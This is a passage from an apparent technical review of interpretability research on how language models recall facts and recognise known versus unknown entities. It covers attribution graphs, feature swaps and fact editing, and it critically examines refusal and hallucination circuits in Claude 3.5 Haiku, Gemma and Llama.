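The Jordan and Dallas graphs are also selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in their paper are successes. The other three quarters may include prompts about facts that the model retrieves in a messier way.

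### What carries over between states

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tried to separate the parts of a graph that many facts share from those that belong to one fact. Birardi and Paulo later extended this work on state capitals. The method tests the influential features of one graph on short prompts about related concepts, such as "Texas" or "capital". Fixed rules then sort the features by their responses. For example, a feature that always peaks on the same word counts as a detector of that word, and a later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is", just before an answer, counts as promoting the answer.

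Birardi took 39 features from the Dallas graph in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and checked them on the Oakland version of the prompt. The 25 features that carried over came from layer 6.3 on average, while the 14 that did not came from layer 16.4 on average. Many of those 14 promoted particular words, such as "Austin".

For the revised version, Birardi and Paulo compared all 1,225 pairs of states. Dallas and Oakland were an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile. On average, two graphs shared 47% of the features found in either one. The overlap fell from 54% in early layers to 29% in late ones, so the general pattern held, though less sharply than in the original pair.

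They also extended the swap experiment from one pair of states to 2,450, counting each direction separately. In each trial they reversed features from the original state's graph and amplified features from the target's. The groups they chose made a large difference:

| Features swapped | Target answer appeared |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
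| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

Swapping the city features rarely worked, and adding them to the other two groups made the result worse. The state features were the most effective single group. These results cover all fifty states and support the intermediate step in the Dallas graph, though they come from a different model.

When Birardi and Paulo chose the best combination and strength for each pair, the success rate rose to 72.8%. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. But features chosen by influence alone, with the same total influence, succeeded only 4.2% of the time. For random features matched in number and layer, the paper gives rates of 0.7% and 4.6% in different comparisons. The method also worked well for book authors (77.8%) and fairly well for company founders (50.0%), but poorly for painters' first names (16.1%). One reason may be that a first name like "Claude"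 has many associations besides the painter.

The random features did suppress the original answer in 83.4% of the state swaps, compared with 92.8% for the features chosen by concept. Disrupting an answer is much easier than replacing it with the right alternative, so simple suppression tests are less convincing. Birardi and Paulo's interventions often involved more than a hundred features and amplified some of them twentyfold, so their random baseline doesn't transfer directly to the Jordan experiment. Still, the fall in the "basketball" logit would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the effect of suppressing a random group of the same size. The small effect on the parallel path is harder to explain as general disruption.

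### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

Comparing Dallas with Oakland changes the prompt as well as the fact, but in *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026), Friedman and Song kept the prompt the same and changed the model. They used an editing method called MEMIT to make a small change to the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 so that the model gives a new answer. One edit changed the model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They drew the graph before and after the edit, using the same transcoder for both.

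For each feature at each position, they calculated the relative change in activation:

δ = (activation after − activation before) / larger of the two

A δ of 1 means that the feature appeared only after the edit, and −1 means that it disappeared. The features were ranked by the size of δ times the change in influence, with influence traced back from "Paris" in the original graph and from "Rome" in the edited one.

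Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited graph were new by this measure, and 27.2% of the features in the original graph had disappeared. Friedman and Song therefore checked how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects with the original answer, such as other places in Paris, where the edit should have had no effect. When they kept only the features whose activations changed more than those of 99% of features on these control prompts, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%. The raw difference between two graphs can evidently be large even when the edit changes a single fact.

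Many of the remaining features on the Eiffel Tower prompt were recognisable. Those that disappeared included features for the Louvre and the French Revolution, and those that appeared responded to Rome, Roman legions, and Romulus and Remus. So the model seems to retrieve a wider set of associations with a place, not only its name. Other high-ranking features had no clear meaning and recurred across unrelated edits. One of them appeared in 12 of the 25 edits examined, and Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing process rather than any particular fact.

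They tested the selected features by activating or suppressing groups of them in the unedited model for 24 of the edits. The table shows how much the answer's logit changed, relative to the average logit, when they altered the top 5% of features. They used the best intervention strength and range of layers for each method.

| Goal | Selected by comparing graphs | Selected by influence |
|---|---|---|
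| Raise the new answer, unfiltered | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, unfiltered | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing graphs helped find features that promote the new answer. For removing the old answer, ranking features by influence worked about as well as comparing graphs, and better with the filter. Birardi and Paulo's swaps showed a similar asymmetry between disrupting an answer and replacing it.

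The edited graphs don't show where the model originally stored the fact. In the Rome example, new features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the subject, but MEMIT had written the new fact into layers 3 to 10, so the editing method partly determined where they appeared. The features that disappeared were mostly in late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model reads out its answer. Friedman and Song also cite evidence that causal tracing is unreliable for choosing the best layer to edit.

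Another problem is that the transcoder learned to imitate the original model, so it fits the edited model less well. When Friedman and Song tested it on 20 edits, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on the edited facts, and completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither changed much on unrelated facts. Some of the difference between the graphs therefore comes from the transcoder's poorer fit. Also, if the edit succeeds, the new answer is itself a stored association, so the graphs compare two facts rather than a fact and a guess.

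### Generic cues in a recall graph

In both the Jordan and Dallas graphs, one set of features promotes a type of answer, such as a sport or a capital, and another carries information about the subject. Both sets contribute to the output, partly through later features and partly through direct edges. The state swaps and the edited facts support this division, since changing features specific to the subject or the answer can change the model's answer without changing which question it answers.

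The features that promote a type of answer would probably also be active when the model is guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku still named a state capital, as a model might if it didn't recognise the city. On the Batkin prompt, the path from "plays" and "sport" might look almost the same as on the Jordan prompt.

This shared part can be large. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, Birardi and Paulo found 119 features that appeared in both and belonged to the same conceptual group. These features carried 50.6% of the influence in the Dallas graph and 49.2% in the Oakland graph. Another 29 features appeared in both graphs but had different labels, which brought the shared total to about 63% in each. About a fifth of the influence came from features found in just one graph. For a more typical pair of states, the shared portion would probably be smaller.

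The labels can make a graph look more specific than it is. Of the 29 features labeled differently in the two graphs, 15 belonged to a "say Austin" group in one and a "say Sacramento" group in the other. A feature active in both is unlikely to represent either city alone. It may promote capitals in general, or any city name that fits the context.

A feature that two recall graphs share could be a generic cue, or it could be part of the retrieval process, for example by helping the model get from a state to its capital. A retrieval feature of this kind might be inactive when the model doesn't know the state. Comparing Dallas with Oakland can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model knows both answers. Distinguishing them requires a prompt that asks the same question about a subject for which the model has no stored answer, as in the comparison between Jordan and Batkin.

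Selecting prompts that the model answers correctly doesn't guarantee recall either. Google DeepMind gives the example of 1,000 athletes whose sports the model hasn't learned. If the model guessed at random among three sports, about 333 of its answers would be correct and could end up in a set of supposedly recalled facts. The 50% probability threshold in the athletes study reduces this risk but can't exclude confident guesses.

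## How Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unknown names

A chat model that has no stored answer can decline the question instead of guessing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a chat assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays, and told it to answer in one word. It apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

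Models learn to guess by predicting text, because a sentence that begins this way usually continues with the name of a sport. Developers then fine-tune the model on conversations so that the assistant declines to answer when it lacks the information. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for the features that produce the refusal and for what turns those features off when the name is Jordan.

### A refusal that is on by default

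In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes "I", the first token of the apology. These features are also active in other text where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

Two groups of features activate "can't answer". One is active in almost any human-assistant conversation, so the model seems to start every reply with some tendency to decline. The other responds to unfamiliar names. It receives input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names in general, which suggests that any name will activate it unless something suppresses it.

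A parallel path runs from sports-related features to features that promote naming a sport. It resembles the sport path in the 18-layer model's Jordan graph and is active here even though the model has no sport to retrieve. The path to the apology is stronger on this prompt.

On the Jordan prompt, features for Michael Jordan activate two further groups of features, which Lindsey and colleagues call "known entity" and "known answer". Both groups have inhibitory edges to the "can't answer" features. As expected, every "can't answer" feature is either inactive on this prompt or less active than on the Batkin prompt.

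Some invented numbers show how the inputs combine. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1:

| Input to "can't answer" | Jordan | Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +2 | +2 |
| Unfamiliar name | 0 | +1 |
| Known entity or answer | −3 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 3 |
| Activation | 0 | 3 |

The chat format alone would be enough to activate the feature. The model names Jordan's sport only because recognising him cancels this input.

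### Finding features that are missing from the graph

An ordinary graph of the answer "Basketball" can't show this, because it leaves out suppressed features. Even if the software added a suppressed feature as a node, pruning would remove it, since it has no influence on the output. The "known answer" features might still appear, but the graph would not show their most important effect, which is on the suppressed features.

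Researchers can still calculate the incoming edges of an inactive feature. In the example, these edges add up to −1 and show which features suppress "can't answer". It is hard to know which inactive feature to examine, because on an average token the inactive features in Haiku's transcoder outnumber the active ones by more than 100,000 to one.

The Anthropic team narrowed the search by pairing prompts about known and unknown names and keeping only features active on at least one prompt. This included the "can't answer" features, which were active on the Batkin prompt, so the researchers could trace what suppressed them on the Jordan prompt. The method works when researchers already suspect which contrast matters, but it misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts. For a less targeted search, they could switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive ones become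 active.

The evidence for this circuit consists of particular features and the connections between them. It doesn't depend on node counts, path lengths or concentration, so it provides little information about the overall shape of the graphs. Comparing the Jordan and Batkin graphs would be a poor test of shape anyway, because the model gives a sport for Jordan and begins an apology for Batkin. A refusal could even look like recall. If a few strong features that are active in every chat lead to one very likely token, the graph will be concentrated and the entropy low, although the model has retrieved nothing about Batkin.

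### Switching the features on and off

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the circuit in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a sport instead of apologising. The paper describes the choice as seemingly random and mentions chess. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the model answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. It adds that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had the same effect.

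The two descriptions are compatible if "random" means that the sport has nothing to do with Batkin, since a model can give the same arbitrary answer every time. The intervention removed the refusal without supplying a fact. This suggests that whether the model answers is partly separate from what it answers, and the features that determine whether it answers can be the same for any well-known person. Chess is an odd choice if the model defaults to the most common sport, though such a strong intervention may have distorted the guess.

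The opposite test inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt. The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty and fit the request for a one-word answer.

Other results didn't fit the circuit as well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was apparently not enough to cause a refusal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the circuit, since in the invented example, adding Batkin's +1 to Jordan's −1 gives 0, which is still below the threshold. More seriously, Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their original activations to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

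### A familiar name without the fact

The circuit also suggests how a model might invent an answer without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

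The graph for Batson resembles the one for Batkin. Features for the assistant's role and two features for unknown names activate "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt are active. When the researchers activated those features, "can't answer" and "unknown name" became weaker and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Inhibiting the "known answer" and "known entity" features made the other two groups substantially more active and eventually produced a refusal. In the invented example, recognition at half of Jordan's strength would contribute −1.5. Adding +2 from the chat format gives 0.5, which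 is below the threshold, so the model would answer.

A familiar name therefore seems to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the specific fact. Anthropic's summary describes this kind of error as recognising a name without having any other information about the person. Haiku probably had some information about Karpathy, since he works on deep learning and the paper in its answer is a landmark in that field. It may have retrieved his field and produced a well-known paper from it. If so, the graph for the wrong answer would contain a real stored association and might be hard to distinguish by shape from the graph for a correct one.

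This one error by one model shows that the mechanism can produce a made-up answer, but it doesn't show how many of Haiku's errors arise this way.

### Recognising entities in Gemma and Llama

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in smaller models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The "unknown" entities are therefore mostly real, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

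For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and of unknown names. The separation score is the difference:

s = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A feature's score for known entities is the share of known entities it is active on minus the share of unknown ones. A feature that is active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that scored well only on films would rank poorly. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

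The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The top known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features also responded as expected to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

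They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, while adding the known-entity direction lowered it slightly. They compared these results with those of steering with ten random features at the same strength. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the autoencoders came from the base model, the results suggest that fine-tuning for refusal used a signal the base model already had.

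Some of the evidence concerns attention patterns, which standard attribution graphs don't explain. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. They attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Because standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they would show that less information arrives from an unknown name, but not that a recognition feature caused the drop.

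A model can also recognise a subject and still get the answer wrong, as the Karpathy example shows. Ferrando and colleagues compared correct answers with errors in another chat model, the older Gemma 2B, excluding refusals. The best single feature, which is also active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 73.2%. This means that it ranks a randomly chosen error and a randomly chosen correct answer in the right order 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

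### Does the model normally use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the same features matter at their normal activations. They first reproduced the main effect on 400 new questions about unknown entities, where steering raised refusals from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had detected refusals by searching for set phrases. That method would have given a steered rate of 92%, so part of the difference from the original result comes from the counting method.

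Next, they changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name:

| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 |
| Same activation as in steering, last name token only | +12.0 |
| High but normal activation, last name token only | +1.5 |

The last change had a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The feature's highest normal activation was about 32, while steering pushed it to about 118.

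Che and Li also swapped activations between 148 matched pairs of questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's activation from an unknown prompt into its known partner reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity feature's activation reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. A similar edit to a direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at normal activations.

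The known-entity feature didn't account for factual recall either. In 500 pairs of questions, the model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name rather than a rare alias. Copying the whole internal state from the last token of the common name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

These results weaken the claim that two individual features control refusal in Gemma, but the model could still use a broader representation of familiarity. Che and Li tested a single direction, the average difference between known and unknown entities. Copying it into known prompts reproduced 27% of the gap in Gemma and 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing it from unknown prompts eliminated 61% of the gap in Gemma but only 7% in Llama, possibly because Llama also carries the same information elsewhere.

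The same doubt applies to Haiku, where the interventions were also unusually strong. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features rather than single ones, and they had traced inhibitory edges at normal activations, so their case doesn't depend on steering alone. But they didn't report swapping normal activations between the Jordan and Batkin prompts, which would test the circuit more directly.

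Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a starker failure in Gemma 2 2B's chat version. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier perfectly separated questions about 50 invented entities from questions about 50 real ones. One sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to fiftyfold didn't change refusals. Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature. This one comes after the attention heads in layers 18 and 20, which may be too late in the model to affect retrieval. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's replication in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature didn't make the model better at judging when to answer.

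### Other chat models

Haiku's default refusal may be specific to how Anthropic trained it, since a model can evidently register that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to decline. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models on real and invented Polish names of similar token length. Classifiers trained on internal activations could distinguish real names from invented ones in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without intervention. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure people and places.

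In Gemma-4-12B, adding or subtracting a single familiarity direction at one layer strongly affected refusals, which rose from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and fell from 73% to zero for unknown ones. Like the earlier steering results, this shows that the direction can control refusals, but not how much the model relies on it at normal values.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe almost the reverse of Haiku's circuit. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. Just before the first token of the reply, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal. Components that favoured answering acted mainly in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too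 weak to outweigh them. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

In these models, the typical failure is a refusal that comes too late or is too weak, whereas in Haiku's Karpathy example, recognizing the name suppresses a refusal that was already active. The order of the layers doesn't establish which response is the default, though, and a question without an answer is a different test from an invented name. Gemma 2 2B also seems less likely to decline than Haiku. Before any steering, its chat version answered about two-thirds of Che and Li's questions about entities it didn't know.

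## Known and invented names in Gemma 2 2B

The base version of Gemma 2 2B was trained only to continue text, so it has no learned tendency to decline. It completes the Batkin prompt with the name of a sport, as Haiku did outside the chat format. Because it names a sport for both the Jordan and Batkin prompts, a difference between their graphs can't come from one completion being an answer and the other an apology.

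The most direct published comparison is a forum post by a single author, who drew graphs for these two prompts with circuit-tracer and tested four other similar pairs of names. The code and both graphs are public, but the work is informal, covers only one model and five English pairs, and includes interventions on only three of them. The author used the per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which have 16,384 features in each of the model's 26 layers. All the prompts are unfinished sentences, because the base model tends to follow a question mark with a line break.

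### More features for the invented name

In all five pairs, the invented name activated more features than the real one. The Jordan prompt had 5,804 active features, and the Batkin prompt had 7,035. The Batkin graph also had more inhibitory edges (9.7 million vs. 6.8 million) and a stronger top edge (a weight of 107.4 vs. 56.7). The counts appear to be from before pruning, since the Jordan graph on Neuronpedia has only 1,305 nodes and 54,984 edges. The author presents the differences as observations, without a causal test.

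Much of the gap may come from the length of the surname, because a feature active on two tokens counts twice. The Jordan prompt has seven positions, one for each of its six words and one for a marker that opens the text. "Batkin" is rare enough that the tokeniser probably splits it into two tokens, which would give the Batkin prompt eight positions. Neuronpedia has circumstantial evidence for this. An automatic description of one Gemma 2 2B feature is '"Bat" followed by certain suffixes', and another lists the surnames Batten and Batson. The split is still an assumption, and running the model's tokeniser on the prompt would show whether it is correct.

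| | Jordan | Batkin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 5,804 | 7,035 | 1.21 |
| Positions (Batkin's assumed) | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| Features per position | 829 | 879 | 1.06 |
| Inhibitory edges | 6.8 million | 9.7 million | 1.43 |
| Possible pairs of features | 16.8 million | 24.7 million | 1.47 |
| Inhibitory edges per possible pair | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

If the assumption is right, the gap falls from 21% in total features to 6% in features per position. An extra position with the Jordan prompt's average of 829 features would account for about two-thirds of the 1,231 additional features. The rest is about 50 features per position, or two per layer at each position. If the count leaves out the opening marker, the averages become 967 and 1,005, a gap of 4%.

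The number of edges grows faster than the number of features, because each edge connects two nodes. Squaring the feature ratio of 1.21 gives 1.47, slightly more than the observed edge ratio of 1.43, so inhibitory edges are a little less common in the Batkin graph relative to the number of possible pairs. The calculation is rough, since a feature can't affect earlier layers or earlier positions, but allowing for the order of positions only lowers the expected ratio to about 1.45. More nodes alone could therefore explain the extra inhibition. A count of excitatory edges would show whether the share of inhibitory edges differs between the graphs.

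The author considers these results consistent with the Haiku findings, but the inhibition that mattered in Haiku was on the Jordan prompt, where features for a known name suppressed the refusal. A larger total number of inhibitory edges for Batkin is not evidence for or against that circuit. The strongest edge is weak evidence because it is one value out of millions and could reflect a single very active feature.

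Even the remaining 6% may have nothing to do with missing facts. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary text and counted active sparse-autoencoder features. Shuffling single words activated more features, especially in the middle layers, with a peak of 81 extra at layer 9. These counts come from a different kind of dictionary, so they aren't comparable with those for Batkin. But they show that unusual input can activate more features even when the model isn't asked for a fact.

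The agreement across all five pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same effect of name length may explain all of them. Most of the other invented names (Zarkon Helmfist, Professor Quixley, the Glorpnax Tower and Darko Plivnic) probably take more tokens than the famous names they replace.

Longer names could also reach a software limit. Hanna and colleagues' tool includes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default in the library version described on its package page. The Jordan and Batkin counts are both below this, but another token with Batkin's average number of features would bring the total to about 7,900, and the graph could then lose some of its edges.

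### Unknown names with confident outputs

The author describes the model's predictions as confident and correct for known names, and scattered and generic for unknown ones. This fits the Jordan pair well, but the other pairs much less:

| Known name | Most likely token | Invented name | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan plays the sport of | basketball (72.8%) | Michael Batkin | golf (12.1%) |
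| Barack Obama was the president of | the (87.4%) | Zarkon Helmfist | the (79.2%) |
| Albert Einstein is famous for discovering | the (59.7%) | Professor Quixley | the (43.9%) |
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris (47.1%) | The Glorpnax Tower | the (70.9%) |
| Lionel Messi plays for the team | of (20.1%) | Darko Plivnic | of (38.9%) |

In two of the five pairs, the model gives its most likely next token a higher probability when the name is invented. That token is "the" at 70.9% for the Glorpnax Tower and "Paris" at 47.1% for the Eiffel Tower. For Messi and the invented player Plivnic, the most likely token is the same, but its probability is almost twice as high for Plivnic.

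This is because the model can predict many of these tokens without the fact. "The" is a natural continuation whether or not the model has stored a tower's location. In each of the Obama, Einstein and Messi pairs, both prompts have the same most likely token, a function word. The model may still have stored the relevant facts. "Relativity" is the fifth most likely token for Einstein, and "Barcelona" is the fourth for Messi. But a graph traced from the most likely token would mostly show how the model handles the sentence's grammar.

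The Jordan pair is the only one in which the top prediction is the right type of answer for both names, and the one in which the invented name leads to clear uncertainty. No token on the Batkin prompt has a probability above 12.1%, so the entropy is at least 3 bits. The five pairs therefore contain only one useful comparison between recalling a fact and guessing one, and the differences in feature counts for the other four may have little to do with recall or guessing.

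### Adding Jordan's features to Batkin's prompt

The author then looked for features that were active on the Jordan prompt and inactive on the Batkin prompt. There were 4,697 of them. The author activated them on the Batkin prompt at various multiples of their strength on the Jordan prompt, with these results:

| Strength | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.4% | golf (12.1%) |
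| 1× | 8.7% | golf (14.4%) |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball (12.5%) |
| 5× | 1.6% | course (28.3%) |
| 10× | 0.6% | course (23.3%) |

At twice the original strength, "basketball" became the most likely answer. At five times, the model no longer named a sport. The author reasonably treats the results at high strengths as disruption, and concludes that features for recognising a known person are enough to make the model invent an answer.

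That conclusion doesn't follow, because the set includes everything that differs between the two prompts. The model may recognise Jordan as a familiar name, and it also retrieves facts about him, including his sport. Copying both the recognition and the facts to the Batkin prompt should make "basketball" more likely, even if recognition contributes nothing.

The set probably contained basketball features. Hanna and colleagues drew a graph for a Spanish version of the Jordan prompt, using the same model and the same Gemma Scope transcoders. They grouped six nodes under "basketball", and four of these are on the word "Jordan", starting at layer 1. Features like these would have been inactive or weaker on "Batkin", so a search for features unique to Jordan would probably select them.

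The post's experiments with Arabic prompts support the same conclusion. On the Arabic version of the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model's most likely answer was Dubai, at 31.9%. When the author copied the tower's features to the prompt about an invented tower, the probability of Dubai rose from 2.8% to 6.8% at the original strength and to 7.5% at twice that strength. Copying Obama's features to the prompt about Zarkon Helmfist made the first word of the Arabic name for the United States the most likely continuation. The copied features evidently carry information about the model's answer to the source prompt, even when that answer is wrong.

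A famous tennis player would make a useful comparison. If copying that player's features to Batkin's prompt raised "tennis" and left "basketball" unchanged, the result would reflect the player's sport and not just that the name is a known one. Birardi's swaps between Dallas and Oakland tested two known subjects in this way, but the post has no such test for athletes.

It is also unclear what the 4,697 features are. They make up 81% of the features active on the Jordan prompt, a surprisingly large share for two prompts that differ only in the surname. This may be because the author matched features by position. In Hanna and colleagues' library, each intervention specifies a layer, a position and a feature. If "Batkin" takes two tokens, every later word moves one place to the right. A feature active on "plays" in both prompts would then have a different position in each, and the search would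 wrongly count it as unique to Jordan.

The numbers fit this explanation. Subtracting 4,697 from 5,804 leaves 1,107 shared features, not much more than the average for a single position. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its activations at "Michael" must be identical in the two prompts. If the later words were misaligned between the prompts, we would expect the overlap to come mostly from that position.

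This would also affect the intervention, placing Jordan's features for "plays" on the second half of "Batkin" and his features for the final "of" on "sport". That might help explain why 81% of Jordan's features, at their original strength, raised the probability of "basketball" to only 8.7%, compared with 72.8% for the real Jordan prompt. Batkin's own features would also still have been active. Position mattered in a separate test, where copying Jordan's English features to the last token of the Arabic prompt led to unrelated English words such as "professionally" and "cards".

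Even with correct alignment, the raw number of features unique to one prompt means little. Friedman and Song judged such counts "close to uninformative on their own" for their edited facts, and the Jordan and Batkin comparison has no control prompts like theirs.

### Removing features from Jordan's prompt

In the reverse experiment, the author removed the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt. The probability of "basketball" fell from 72.8% to 42.3%, a drop of about 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random features lowered it by an average of 29.2 points. The author reports this as a failed control and concludes that removing so many features disrupts the model generally.

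The control is less informative than it seems, because the random sets were probably almost the same as the original one. Only about 830 of the transcoders' roughly 426,000 features are active at each position, and removing inactive features has no effect. Features chosen at random from all 426,000 would therefore have made almost no difference. The random sets caused a drop of 29 points, so their features must have come mainly from those active on the prompt.

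But only 1,107 of the active features are outside the tested set. Any random selection of 4,697 from the 5,804 active features must therefore include at least 3,590 of the features supposedly unique to Jordan, and on average it would include about 3,800 (81%). Two sets that overlap this much can be expected to do similar damage, so the result doesn't show whether features specific to Jordan are important.

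The author also tested a much smaller set of 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein and inactive for their invented counterparts. Removing them lowered the probability by 1.8 points, while removing 535 random features lowered it by an average of 7.0 points. The author infers from this that the shared features have no special role in recognising names and that recognition is spread over thousands of features.

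Here one set is five times as large as the other, and damage doesn't seem to be proportional to the number of features. In the author's two random tests, almost nine times as many features caused only about four times the drop. If the same pattern held for smaller sets, 106 random features would cause a drop of about 2.4 points. If damage were proportional, they would cause a drop of about 1.4 points, which is less than the shared features caused. The shared features could therefore be either more or less important than average, and only testing 106 random features would show which. Friedman and Song avoid this problem by giving their random sets the same number of nodes as the sets they test.

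Six prompts are also too few to identify features for recognition. A feature could be active for the three famous names and inactive for the three invented ones because of spelling, or because the famous people all appear in a certain kind of text. Ferrando and colleagues used a much larger set of names, with half for selecting features and 40% for testing. The post's 106 features are concentrated in layers 4 to 10, which roughly matches the peak around layer 9 in that study, but features in similar layers don't necessarily do the same thing.

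### A model with nothing to decline

In Haiku, activating the features for known names made the model answer instead of apologising. The base version of Gemma 2 2B already answered without any intervention, and its most likely sport for Batkin was golf, which is as made up as basketball would be. The intervention changed which sport the model named, so it can't show that recognising a name makes a model start guessing. The base model has no obvious counterpart to Haiku's inhibitory circuit, because it has no refusal to inhibit.

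The chat version of Gemma 2 2B is a better place to look for one. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google trained this version on examples that encourage refusals. When they asked a chat model about an invented player called Wilson Brown, it declined to answer. When they activated the feature for known entities, it made up an answer instead. That feature also responds to known films, cities and songs, so it is unlikely to contain the name of a sport. Activating it therefore separates recognition from content much better than copying thousands of features from Jordan's prompt, although it lowered refusals only slightly overall.

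The package page for Hanna and colleagues' library lists a demonstration that applies the base model's transcoders to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers could therefore graph the same pair of names, one known and one unknown, in both versions. A difference between the names that appeared only in the chat version might be related to refusal, but one that appeared in both versions would need another explanation.

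### Other comparisons on open models

Graphs that compare known with unknown names are hard to find for other open models. The August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues lists several replications of Anthropic's work, on topics such as state capitals, French antonyms, ambiguous sentences and comparing years. None of these examples compares known and invented names, although people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then.

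Ferrando and colleagues studied the same contrast without attribution graphs. They ran Gemma 2 2B and 9B on known and unknown entities, copied internal states from the known prompts to the unknown ones, and measured how far each copied state restored the preference for the right answer. The results matched the earlier account of recall in other models. Copying states locates the steps at which a known name affects the answer, whereas a count of active features includes every difference, relevant or not.

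*Localising recognition* looks for a small set of neurons that distinguishes known from unknown entities. Its motivation is that sparse autoencoders can find a recognition feature without showing how the model computes it. It checks the neurons by using them to extract a list of entities that the model knows. An attribution graph could in principle show how the model computes such a feature by tracing what activates it, but the forum post didn't trace its 106 shared features this way.

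*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares graph shapes for images on a larger scale, with 150 answers from Gemma 3 4B against the forum post's five pairs. GPT-5 labelled 50 of the answers as correct and 100 as containing errors. The paper measures path depth, the number of layers and token positions that the paths span, and how evenly activation is spread over features. However, its groups differ in whether the answer is right, not in whether the model has a stored fact. A model can misread a picture of a familiar object, and it can guess correctly about an unfamiliar one.

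## Graph statistics and wrong answers

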